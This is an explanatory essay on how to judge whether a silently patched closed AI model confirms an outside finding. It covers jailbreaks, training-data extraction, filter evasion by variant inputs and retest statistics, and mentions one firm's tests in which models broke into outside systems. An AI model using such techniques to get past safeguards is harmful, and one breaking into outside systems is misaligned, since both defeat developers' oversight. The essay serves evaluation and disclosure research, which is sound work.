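# What a Silent Patch Shows About an Outside Finding on an AI Model

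## How closed AI models are changed after an outside report

A closed AI model is one that people can use but cannot inspect. The developer runs it on its own computers and answers requests over the internet, as with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Outsiders still find faults in these models. Some find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Others find leaks of private data, or glitch tokens, which are entries in a model's vocabulary that rarely appeared in its training data and that make it behave oddly. Many of these people report what they found, and sometimes the fault then disappears without an announcement from the developer.

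In spring 2026, a researcher found that a very long, repetitive request made Google's Gemini abandon its task and output unrelated text: program code, a stranger's blog post, names and email addresses. The researcher believed this was memorised training data and reported it to Google's Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for security flaws. Google closed the report as "Intended Behavior" because it presented no clear attack scenario. Later the same request got an ordinary answer, and Google announced nothing. In *Training Data Vomit* (2026), an article about the episode, the researcher concluded that "the patch defines the bug", meaning that no company repairs something that works. The account rests on the researcher's word alone, and it describes the fix as almost immediate in one passage and gradual in another.

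Mark Pesce, an IT consultant, had been more careful two years earlier. He had found a prompt that made several models produce gibberish, and some time after he wrote about it, ChatGPT and Copilot stopped doing so. They "seem to have been updated", he wrote in a column excerpted in Vumetric's *Big Tech's eventual response to my LLM-crasher bug report was dire* (2024). He was right to write "seem", because he had no way to check whether they had been. If a reported failure disappears from a closed model and the developer says nothing, does that confirm the finding, and does it mean that the fault is gone?

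### The demonstration and the underlying weakness

A researcher's report normally contains a demonstration, the specific prompt or procedure that shows the failure. The demonstration works because of an underlying weakness in the model or system. Security writers call the demonstration the exploit and the weakness the vulnerability.

The difference between blocking an attack and fixing the weakness behind it is easiest to see in ordinary software. Suppose a website takes whatever a visitor types into a form and pastes it into a database command. A visitor could then delete the customer records by typing a database command instead of a name. The owner could add a firewall that blocks any request containing that command. This would stop the demonstrated attack, but a visitor could get past the firewall by wording the command differently, because the site still pastes text into commands. Alternatively,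 the owner could rewrite the code so that the database treats everything a visitor types as data and never as an instruction, which would remove the weakness and stop every attack that relied on it.

A patch is any change by the developer that stops a demonstration from working, whether or not it removes the underlying weakness. A silent patch is one the developer does not announce or explain. An acknowledgement is a statement by the developer that the finding is real. A developer can patch a model without acknowledging the finding, or acknowledge a weakness it does not know how to patch.

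In 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, described a program that automatically generates a practically unlimited number of jailbreaks. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing. They expected some of their exact jailbreak strings to stop working after a while, but thought it unclear whether anyone could ever fully remove the underlying weakness.

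### What an outsider can see

An outsider can see only what goes into a closed model and what comes out, which is mostly text, along with the response time and any error message. Some developers also reveal token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was. Outsiders can't see the weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model itself, the filters around the model, or the developer's internal log of changes.

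Most models pick their words partly at random, so a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next even though the model hasn't changed. Because one failed retry is weak evidence of a patch, researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack gets the forbidden result.

### Where a developer can intervene

The outermost place to make a change is the input filter, a separate check that blocks a request before the model reads it. The outsider then gets a stock refusal or an error, often very quickly. The filter may also block harmless requests that resemble the demonstration. A variant test, which tries a different-looking input that relies on the same weakness, may still succeed. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes complaints about harmless requests being blocked. After an update in late August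 2026, Gemini app users reported refusals of innocent creative writing and even of a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. Google's release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The source is a blog about AI's downsides and relays forum posts, so it is better evidence of what users noticed than of what Google did. Outsiders can't be sure whether a filter or the model itself refused a request.

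An output filter checks the model's answer instead. When it blocks an answer, the text typically starts normally and then breaks off or is replaced by a notice. This means the model still complied with the request and only the delivery of its answer failed.

The system prompt is the instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Changing it tends to show in the model's tone and habits across many topics, but may show only in the chat product, because companies that build on the model usually write their own instructions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the system prompt of one ChatGPT model in January 2026 to make it more conversational.

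Further training changes the model's weights, so it can reach the underlying weakness, though it can also just teach the model to refuse the demonstration. An outsider would expect refusals in the model's own varying words and changed answers to related questions. Control prompts, which are unrelated to the finding but tested alongside it, help show whether the model has changed in general. In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to users in distress, the sort of broad update that could also break a jailbreak. The company sometimes rolls models back too. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had picked up more content flags. The withdrawal also removed any jailbreak specific to that version, whether or not anyone had reported it.

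Changes to the settings around a model can also alter its behavior, and developers sometimes make them by accident. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers. The change also mistakenly reduced the "Extended" setting, which users choose when they want more reasoning. OpenAI restored it on 4 February and explained the error then. A demonstration that depended on long reasoning could have failed for those 25 days and then worked again.

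The tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a set vocabulary before the model processes it. A developer could remove a glitch token by changing this vocabulary, but the model's weights depend on it, so such a change normally comes with a new model. Paying customers might notice that the same text now counts as a different number of tokens.

Withdrawn features are easier to spot. Programs reach a model through an application programming interface (API), and if an attack needs one of the API's options, the developer can remove it. Software that used the option then gets errors, or the setting stops having any effect. In July 2026, TechDevNotes (2026), an independent tracker, recorded that Google had deprecated three Gemini API settings that control how randomly a model picks its next token. The entry does not include a reason for the change or link it to an attack.

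A developer can use account rules to restrict access, either by suspending the researcher's account or by limiting some abilities to approved users. OpenAI's *Models* lists cybersecurity models meant for authorised vulnerability research separately from general models with safeguards suited to defensive work. Under such rules, a demonstration may fail from one account while it still works from another.

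Finally, the developer can change its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do. The new clause is public, so anyone can compare it with the old one. The model itself stays the same, so the demonstration in the report still works, but running it now breaches the terms.

### Products, snapshots and aliases

Anyone who retries a demonstration needs to know whether the model is still the same, and the name on the screen doesn't reliably show this. A chat product such as ChatGPT combines a model with a system prompt, filters, tools and settings, and the developer can change any of these at any time. The API gives more direct access to the model. Developers promise more stability there because other companies build software on the API and complain when it changes.

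A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the developer says will stay fixed. An alias is a general name that the developer can point at a new snapshot at any time. In an example from OpenAI's *Changelog* in July 2026, requests for `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Google swaps the model behind its "latest" names with every release and gives two weeks' notice by email. It promises only that its stable models "usually don't change".

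The date in a model's name used to help identify the version, but developers have begun to leave it out. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is itself a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one name under snapshots and aliases, and it has no date. One name can also cover two models at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026 but left the July version running in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding tool. Two researchers who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" that week could have reported conflicting but correct results because they were testing different versions.

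Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that the company never silently changes models in the API, apart from one name that it expressly marked as changeable. The programmer Simon Willison preserved the remark on his blog (Willison (2025)). An outsider can give this commitment some weight because it is clear and comes from a named person, but it concerns only the model. Anthropic says that the weights behind a name stay fixed while the systems around them can change, including the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers (filters) and the logic that picks each token. It tells customers who notice odd differences on a stable model that an update to these systems is the most likely cause. A demonstration can therefore stop working on a snapshot whose weights have not changed.

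### From report to publication

AI researchers have borrowed computer security's established routine for telling a company about a flaw. The researcher first reports the flaw privately. The company then triages the report by trying to reproduce the failure, judging how serious it is and deciding whether it falls within the rules of its reporting programme. The researcher keeps quiet during an embargo while the company works on a fix, and then publishes. The embargo is commonly ninety days, which is how long the team that got ChatGPT to leak training data in 2023 waited.

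When this process works, most of what happened becomes public. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) describes a typical case. In November, the security firm Varonis discovered that an intruder who had taken over one chatbot on a Google service could secretly follow its conversations and sometimes interfere with other bots. Google issued a patch in June 2026, and the public learned about it in July.

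Reports about a model's behaviour fit this routine less well. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Nine of the systems allow public disclosure, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. They also differ in what they accept. Google's reward programme covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company distinguishes, while complaints about forbidden content go elsewhere. A ticket marked "Intended Behavior" may therefore mean only that the security programme does not handle that kind of fault, and the people who train the model may still want to fix it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the access route and the user's location to act on a report, but most forms only have a field for the model's name. Without the other details, nobody can later establish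 whether a researcher's retest reached the system that originally failed.

Triage decisions can also change. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) recounts a report to OpenAI about data leaking between ChatGPT users. OpenAI reopened the case, validated it, gave it the top priority rating and paid $2,000. The public entry now has the status "accepted and fixed", so readers don't have to infer the acknowledgement from the model's behaviour.

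The date of a developer's public statement does not reliably show when it learned of a problem. In late July 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. Irregular considered all the breaches a single issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four developers disclosed it separately, up to seven weeks apart, with Google last.

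### Why developers stay silent

Developers have a legitimate security reason not to explain a patch, because an explanation gives attackers a hint. The hint is most useful to them when the patch blocks only the specific attack that was demonstrated. Competition also encourages secrecy. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with rivals, even when rival models could plausibly have the same weakness.

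Developers may also be unable to give a good explanation. Sanders wrote in a comment that Willison (2024) recorded that training is "more discovery than invention" and that OpenAI often does not know exactly what it will produce. He added that the company had long wanted to publish notes on how each model differs from the last, but feared that a shallow story would give false confidence. The number of changes also makes them harder to explain, and OpenAI leaves some small alterations to ChatGPT out of its public log.

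*Training Data Vomit* suggests that Google denies the flaw to avoid paying the reward and then uses the report for free. Google may have done this, but the article's only evidence is that Google rejected the report and the demonstration later stopped working, which is what the motive is supposed to explain. Google would have had just as little to announce if the change that ended the demonstration had been for another purpose.

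## What follows when a reported failure disappears

A developer can patch a product and still deny that anything was wrong with it. SquareX, a browser security firm, reported that an attacker could run commands on a user's computer through a little-documented API in Comet, Perplexity's AI web browser. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reports that Perplexity blocked the attack but disputed the research. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims* quotes the company calling the claims "entirely false" on the grounds that the attack needed developer mode, the user's consent and software installed by hand. SquareX replied that Perplexity had silently updated Comet after the demonstration and that outside researchers had replicated the attack.

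The two companies were partly arguing about different things. Hackread's *Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control* reports that the attack still worked the day before the fix, then failed with a new error message, "Local MCP is not enabled". (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting AI programs to outside tools.) That message is good evidence that the API existed and that Perplexity switched it off, but not of how easily a criminal could have met the conditions Perplexity listed.

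### The claims inside a finding

A typical report makes at least four claims: the output occurred, the researcher's explanation of it is right, the weakness is general, and the weakness is serious. Readers often also infer from the patch that the developer believes the finding is real. A patch supports some of these claims much better than others.

A silent patch is fairly good evidence that the reported failure occurred if the change is specific to the demonstration, because a developer has little reason to block an input that does nothing unusual. By the time the patch appears, though, the researcher usually has better evidence, such as complete transcripts or a colleague who got the same result.

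A patch is much weaker evidence for the explanation of a failure than for the failure itself. In the Gemini case, Google had a reason to stop its product from printing what looked like strangers' personal details whether the model had memorised them or made them up. The patch is about as likely under either explanation, so it doesn't show which is correct. To establish that, someone would have to find the same text in a source that predates the model.

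When one demonstration stops working, that reveals little about whether the weakness is general, which depends on what happens with other inputs and other models. It is also hard to judge from a patch how serious the weakness was, because developers fix trivial faults when the fix takes ten minutes and leave serious ones alone when nobody knows how to fix them.

The fifth claim seems the easiest to support, since the developer itself makes the patch. But a patch shows only that somebody at the company thought a change was worth making. Perplexity's engineers may have accepted everything SquareX reported, or they may have thought the API was not worth arguing about.

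### Rival explanations

All of this assumes that the developer changed something because of the report. The demonstration may have stopped working for other reasons, and most of them lead to different predictions about what an outsider will see next.

| Why the demonstration stopped | What an outsider should then see |
|---|---|
| The developer blocked the demonstration | Close copies fail, but different-looking inputs that rely on the same weakness still work |
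| The developer repaired the weakness | The demonstration and its variants all fail, including variants nobody has published |
| An unrelated update broke it | Control prompts give changed answers too, and the date fits a release better than it fits the report |
| Chance in sampling | More attempts succeed at about the old rate, and control prompts give the same answers as before |
| The tester used a different access path | The demonstration still works through the original product, model name or region |
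| The developer acted against the tester's account | The demonstration still works from other accounts |
| Precaution or publicity management | The change follows press coverage more closely than the private report, and covers a whole topic or only the famous example |
| The published report entered the training data | The change arrives with a new model trained after publication, which may recognise the demonstration and describe it |

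These explanations can overlap, because a developer may well block a demonstration to manage publicity. An outsider can establish that the developer blocked it, for instance by showing that variants still work, without establishing why.

Account restrictions are an often overlooked reason that a reported failure disappears, and testing an attack can easily trigger one. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles requests in its coding tool Codex that look like suspicious cyber activity. An automated classifier sends the request to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber abilities. After repeated flags, OpenAI can send all of an account's requests there until the user gets approval through its Trusted Access programme or the restriction lapses. A researcher who spends an afternoon confirming a jailbreak could trigger this restriction and find that evening that the jailbreak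 no longer works because a different model is answering, even though the original model may not have changed.

The tester can detect this switch, though perhaps not always. Vaughan notes that it appears in a notice inside the product and in the model field of the API's response logs. But in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user quoted a notice in which the company was still planning to add such notifications across its Codex products, so some people were presumably getting the weaker model without knowing it. OpenAI also warns in its developer documentation that it may temporarily limit access while it reviews flagged activity, and that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research. The problem predates these systems, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies guarantee access to good-faith researchers who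 follow their guidelines, because account suspensions impede independent safety evaluations.

How a researcher accesses a model can affect the result of a retest, even when nobody has flagged anything. OpenAI began piloting special access for defensive security work in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Under the company's current rules, an approval covers one person or service in one workspace or project, for one model and one product. A researcher approved in one project may therefore get a different result when retesting in another.

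Precaution weakens the inference from a patch more than publicity does, because conscientious developers often make changes as a precaution. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it deployed what it called its most comprehensive cybersecurity safeguards so far, while saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). If a jailbreak had stopped working that week, its discoverer could easily have mistaken a general precaution for a response to their report.

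The last explanation in the table doesn't require anyone to have decided to fix the fault. Developers train new models on internet text, including articles about jailbreaks, so a later model's training data may contain both the demonstration and an explanation of why it is an attack. For a glitch token the effect could be more direct, because every article about the token makes it less rare in the next model's training data. In that case, the researcher's explanation was right, and publishing it helped remove the fault.

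### How far a disappearance should move a belief

How much a disappearance adds to the case for a finding depends on how often demonstrations disappear when the finding is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

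posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a researcher reports that a model leaks training data, and a careful reader gives a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, that the leak is real. If it is not real, the model did produce the odd output but made the text up. Suppose also that if the leak is real, there is a 0.6 probability that the demonstration will stop working within a few months.

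If the leak is not real, the demonstration might still stop working because of an unrelated update or bad luck on the retest. If that probability is 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, the posterior odds are 12 to 1, and the probability that the leak is real rises to 12/13, or about 0.92.

Suppose instead that this developer patches any publicized finding, real or not, so that the second probability is 0.4. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the reader should end at only 0.60. The outsider sees the same thing in both cases, and the results differ only because of how the developer handles false alarms, which is what a researcher whose demonstration has vanished is least likely to know.

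The conclusion also depends on the prior. A reader who started at 0.1, perhaps because the report consisted of one cropped screenshot, would reach 0.57 with the favourable likelihood ratio and 0.14 with the unfavourable one. A patch adds little support to a poorly evidenced finding unless the developer rarely changes anything by accident or for show.

Knowing when a failure disappeared can make its disappearance more informative. Suppose, again for illustration, that unrelated changes break demonstrations of a certain kind on 1% of days. The chance of such a coincidence is then 1% on the day after a report, but 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, over a ninety-day embargo. SquareX could say that its attack worked one day and failed the next, which makes a coincidence hard to believe. A researcher who retries the prompt only after the embargo loses most of this advantage, which a daily automated retest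 would have preserved. Outsiders can also try to measure the rate of accidental breakage.

A developer that wants to avoid embarrassment or is taking precautions will also act fast, so a quick change doesn't rule out either explanation. But if the change comes the day after a private report, before any journalist has called, concern about publicity is a less likely motive.

### Failing by chance

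The researcher has to establish that a demonstration has stopped working before asking why. Suppose a jailbreak works on 20% of attempts. If nothing has changed, the probability that it fails five times in a row is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so about a third of the researchers who retried it five times would wrongly conclude that the developer had patched it. It takes 14 straight failures for that probability to drop below 5%.

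If an attack has success rate p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. For an attack that works half the time, 5 straight failures bring that probability below 5%. It takes 59 for an attack that works 5% of the time, and 299 for one that works 1% of the time. The 5% threshold applies to the probability of such a run if the model is unchanged. The probability that the model is unchanged, given such a run, also depends on the prior and on how likely the run would be after a patch.

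*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that one refusal doesn't establish that a model will refuse the same request every time. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. When they took one answer per request, none counted as a success by any of their three measures. They then asked for 100 answers to each request with the same settings, and they report two measures for this test. By the stricter one, in which another AI model scored how specific and convincing each answer was, half of the requests produced at least one success. By the looser one, which only checks for standard refusal phrases, all of them did. Some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, and the researchers had not checked the scoring model against human judgements, so the 50% is approximate, though still well above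 zero.

The gap between the two measures can itself mislead researchers. Nguyen and colleagues also tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. These attacks succeeded in 96% of cases when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and in 2.7% under the stricter measure. With one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers merely translated the request back into English. If the researcher counts such answers as successes in March and a colleague doesn't in June, the attack will seem to have stopped working.

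Borderline requests seem to need more retries than others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model varies its wording. An AI judge classed each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Its verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, these unstable requests clustered where the rules are unclear. The verdict changed for 89% of requests about copyrighted text and for none about self-harm. At temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% of the verdicts still changed, partly because of tiny differences in hardware arithmetic and partly because the judge was inconsistent. These were plain requests to small models, so the percentages may not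 carry over to jailbreaks on a large commercial one.

Luck can also affect which results get reported in the first place. A researcher who tries 300 prompts, each with a 1% chance of success, will see about three successes. If the report includes those three, nearly every later retest of them will fail even if the developer has changed nothing. This is hard to rule out with small samples. One success in five attempts suggests a rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. At the lower end, an unchanged model would be expected to fail fourteen times in a row. A comparison therefore needs many attempts both before and after the patch, and the earlier ones cannot be made once the model has been patched.

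The retests should also be independent of one another. Fourteen tries from one account in one afternoon may all meet the same restriction and so amount to roughly one observation. Fresh conversations spread over several days and accounts give stronger evidence, where the developer's rules allow them.

### When the fix is expensive

Some patches have almost no downside for the developer, while others remove features that customers pay for. In 2024, OpenAI and Google restricted options in their APIs after researchers used those options to extract part of a model. Many people find such a sacrifice convincing because they think a company wouldn't give up something useful over a finding it believed was false.

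A silent patch is evidence that the developer took the finding seriously, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the patch cost. Let q be the probability the developer gives to the finding, L the loss it expects if the finding is real and it does nothing, and C the cost of the patch. A developer that weighs these sensibly will patch when q × L is greater than C, so an outsider who sees the patch can infer that q is greater than C / L. Suppose the loss would be $10 million. A filter that costs $10,000 shows only that the developer gave the finding a probability above 0.1%, which it might give to almost any report it receives. Removing a feature worth $2 million shows that it gave the finding a probability above 20%.

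American evidence law contains the same idea. Courts generally refuse to treat an offer to settle a lawsuit as proof that the claim is valid, partly because the person making the offer may just want to end the dispute. The committee that drafted the rule remarked that the strength of this argument depends on how large the offer is relative to the claim. Someone who offers $500 to settle a $100,000 lawsuit may just want it to end, but an offer of $90,000 is harder to explain that way.

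The main objection comes from the same arithmetic. The inference depends on the ratio of cost to possible loss, and with AI the possible loss can be very large. If the developer fears a loss of $1 billion, removing the $2 million feature shows only that it gave the finding more than a 0.2% chance of being right. Expensive precautions against catastrophic misuse are therefore poor evidence that the developer believes in any particular route to it. OpenAI, for example, adopted cyber safeguards without definitive evidence of the danger, and they inconvenienced legitimate programmers, who reported dozens of false alarms, according to Vaughan.

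Publicity weakens the inference further. If patching brings a benefit B whether or not the finding is real, such as an end to bad headlines, the outsider can infer only that q is greater than (C − B) / L. Once B is as large as C, the outsider can infer nothing from the patch about what the developer believes.

Outsiders may also misjudge how much the developer thought it was giving up, because they see what users lose. The developer may not have foreseen that a filter would refuse many harmless requests, or it may have planned to retire the feature anyway. A patch that gives up a lot still deserves real weight as evidence that the developer believed the finding when the worst case is modest, the feature was popular and the change came soon after a private report. A filter that gives up little is hardly evidence of belief, though it may still help to show that the output occurred.

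Even a developer's firm belief can be wrong. The developer has the weights and the logs, so its opinion is worth more than an outsider's, but engineers with a deadline may disable whatever a report mentions before they have worked out what went wrong. When SquareX spoke to Help Net Security for *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, Perplexity had not publicly documented its change. SquareX's head of research said he didn't know what the company would do next and hoped it would not silently turn the API back on.

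### When nothing changes

By Bayes' rule, if a patch is some evidence for a finding, the lack of one is some evidence against it, though the effect is usually small. In the first illustrative case above, the demonstration keeps working with probability 0.4 if the leak is real and 0.95 if it isn't, so a reader who started at 0.5 should drop to 0.30. If the developer patches only one real finding in five, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.95, and the reader should drop only to 0.46.

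Developers probably leave many real findings unfixed. They may not know how to remove the weakness, as Zou and colleagues suspected of their automatically generated jailbreaks. The report may have gone to a security programme that doesn't handle that kind of fault, or a fix may harm ordinary use more than the fault does. Sometimes the developer hasn't got to it yet. OpenAI's first closing of the ticket in Uzonyi's case, for example, did not refute the finding.

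Other people can also try a demonstration that still works. If ten independent researchers reproduce an output, that is much stronger evidence that it occurs than any patch could be. They can also vary the input and test the explanation. A silent patch prevents this, at least on the live product, and is itself only modest circumstantial evidence of the failure. A researcher who wants to persuade others does better to have colleagues replicate the finding before the developer acts.

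### Repairs as evidence in court

Courts have argued about this inference since the nineteenth century, in cases where an owner makes a machine safer after an accident and the injured person cites the repair as proof of fault. The rule against using repairs this way goes back to an English railway case of 1869, *Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Rly Co*. Baron Bramwell, one of the judges, thought it would be "barbarous" to treat people's efforts to prevent another accident as evidence against them. He said this would mean that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

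*Who Knew?* (Boyko and Vacca, 2007) recounts that American courts at first rejected the rule, and that nearly every state later adopted it. The Supreme Court of Minnesota adopted it in 1883, reversing its own earlier decisions. It reasoned that a person may have taken all the care the law requires and still add safeguards after an unexpected accident, and that the most careful people are the most likely to do so. Treating repairs as admissions of fault would therefore harm them most.

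The U.S. Supreme Court followed in 1892 with *Columbia & Puget Sound R. Co. v. Hawthorne*. A pulley of about fifty pounds had come off its shaft in a sawmill and badly injured a worker. Only a common nut had held it on, and the pulley could unscrew the nut as it turned. After the accident, the owner put a rod through the shaft, with nuts on the end to keep the pulleys on, and laid planks underneath to catch any that fell. The rod dealt with the weakness itself, while the planks only limited its effects, much like an output filter. The trial judge let the jury hear about these changes, and it awarded the worker $10,000. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the changes had "no legitimate tendency to prove" earlier negligence and would prejudice the jury.

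The modern federal version is *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It concerns "subsequent remedial measures", meaning steps that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely. Nobody may use such steps to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The advisory committee that drafted the rule understood it to cover changes in company rules as well as physical repairs, so it could plausibly cover a new clause in a usage policy.

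The first of the committee's two reasons concerns proof. A repair is not really an admission, because the injury may equally have come from pure accident or the victim's own carelessness. The committee conceded that this reason could not justify the rule by itself, since the inference from repair to fault "is still a possible one". It therefore treated a repair as weak evidence of fault, a milder position than the Supreme Court took in 1892. Courts have continued to differ. Boyko and Vacca cite a federal appeals court that in 1983 saw little relevance in a later repair, and a Maryland court that in 1985 accepted that one could in theory infer a defect from it.

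The second reason, which the committee called "more impressive", is a policy concern that people may hesitate to make things safer if every repair can be used against them in court. This is a reason to keep even strong evidence from a jury, but it has no bearing on whether the inference is correct. Someone who wants to know whether an AI model leaked data can still weigh a patch as evidence, and would be wrong to cite Rule 407 as authority that patches prove nothing.

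The first reason also applies to AI, but with less force than in a negligence case. Negligence depends on what the owner should have known and done before the accident, and Bramwell was criticizing people who judge the past by later knowledge. A finding about an AI model usually concerns only whether a weakness existed, and a developer that has learned something since the report may have learned it by finding that weakness. A patch is therefore better evidence of a weakness than of blame. Rule 407 also excludes repairs as proof of a product defect, but only since a 1997 amendment, which the committee explained by citing the view of most federal appeals courts.

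The policy reason also applies, to some extent, outside court. If researchers and journalists present every silent patch as an admission of fault, developers have one more reason to delay a repair or disguise it as part of a larger update. Researchers can reduce that risk by reporting the change separately from any claim about motive.

The rule's exceptions also show what a repair can prove. A court may admit evidence of a repair to challenge a witness's credibility or, if the other side disputes the point, to show who owned or controlled something or whether a precaution was feasible. The committee cited a case in which a later redesign of an aircraft part showed that a safer design had been possible. In another, a contractor put up warning signs after an accident, which showed that it controlled that stretch of road. Similar inferences apply to a closed model. If a developer says that it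 can't prevent a certain output and the output then stops across thousands of attempts, the change is strong evidence that prevention was feasible. If the developer says that the behaviour comes from another company's software, a change it made itself is evidence of control. Neither inference requires guessing what the developer thought of the report.

Boyko and Vacca were mainly interested in a gap in the rule, where the owner made the improvement before hearing of the injury. A manufacturer might add a guard to a machine to keep up with competitors, unaware that someone had lost a finger on the old model a week earlier. Read literally, Rule 407 still excludes the guard as proof of fault, although an injury the manufacturer didn't know about could hardly have deterred it from adding the guard. The equivalent for a closed AI model is an unrelated update, and the main question is when the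 developer learned of the finding. A researcher who reported privately has a dated ticket that helps show this, while one who only published a blog post can't be sure that anyone at the company has read it.

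## Testing variants after the patch

Testing variants of a demonstration can sometimes show whether the developer blocked that one input or repaired the weakness behind it, which retrying the original cannot do. The best-documented example is a leak of training data from ChatGPT, which outsiders kept probing after OpenAI blocked the original request.

### A leak that the researchers could verify

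In July 2023, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities noticed that ChatGPT would comply with a certain kind of repetitive request for a while, then start producing unrelated text. The team called this divergence. Other people noticed it in early August but did not realise what the text was. The team worked it out by comparing the output with a public collection of web text and finding long passages that matched.

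In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report that $200 worth of requests to gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model OpenAI sold through its API, produced more than 10,000 different passages of training data. The longest was over 4,000 characters, and some contained real people's contact details.

OpenAI had not published its training data, so the team needed another way to show that the model had not made these passages up. They merged four public datasets, which other groups had compiled for training language models, into nine terabytes of text and searched it for word-for-word matches. Short matches could be coincidences, so the team checked how long such matches get by looking for overlaps with news articles written after the data was collected. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, so they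 doubled that figure and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

This method misses a lot, because ChatGPT almost certainly learned from pages that are not in the nine terabytes. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 of them on the web, while the automatic search had found 70. But the method rarely labels invented text as memorized, an error that would have invalidated the finding. The Gemini report of 2026 needed this kind of evidence. Nasr and colleagues had it before they told OpenAI anything, so their case never depended on how the company reacted.

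### One demonstration and two weaknesses

The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023, waited ninety days and published on 28 November. They thanked OpenAI in the paper for collaborating on a mitigation, but did not describe the mitigation.

The researchers also argued that the easy fixes would be superficial. OpenAI could stop the demonstration from working by training the model to refuse the repetitive request or by putting a filter in front of it, but the model would still have memorised its training data and could still diverge. SecurityWeek's *Simple Attack Allowed Extraction of ChatGPT Training Data* quotes the researchers, who called memorisation and divergence the underlying vulnerabilities and warned that attacks that "don't look at all like" theirs could exploit them.

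This was still a prediction at that point, and the team's own results could have misled testers. The team had tried a closely related kind of request and reported that it never made ChatGPT leak, because it never made the model diverge. That result gave anyone designing a filter from the paper or choosing variants to test a reason to leave out such requests.

### Retests after publication

Journalists who looked into the attack after publication came to different conclusions. SecurityWeek reported that it no longer worked. Engadget's *A 'silly' attack made ChatGPT reveal real phone numbers and email addresses* describes a slightly altered request that eventually got ChatGPT to reveal someone's name and Skype ID.

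Both reports could be accurate. Nasr and colleagues had found that the most effective wordings of their request produced over 100 times as much memorised text as the least effective. Two people who chose different wordings could therefore get opposite results from the same unpatched model. Engadget does not mention checking its result against older web pages. In the researchers' sample, 86% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details did contain memorised ones. The name and ID were therefore probably genuine, though that sample came from before the patch.

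A reporter at The Decoder tried the demonstration on three setups for the article *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. GPT-3.5 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, still diverged into random text. The same model on OpenAI's own API kept repeating endlessly as requested and leaked nothing. GPT-4 blocked the request.

The leak appeared to be gone from OpenAI's API, but the model on Azure appeared unpatched, so someone who tested only one service would have been misled about the other. The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI had changed its own service, or the model version it ran there, and the change had not reached Microsoft's copy. Chance may also have contributed, as the article doesn't give the number of attempts. The reporter could not confirm that the text from Azure was training data, so the test shows that the model there still diverged,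 but not whether it still leaked training data.

GPT-4 also had the fault, as Dropbox showed six weeks after Nasr and colleagues said that, as far as they knew, their attack worked on no other commercial model they had tested. Until then, a reader could reasonably have taken the block on GPT-4 for a mere precaution on a model without the fault.

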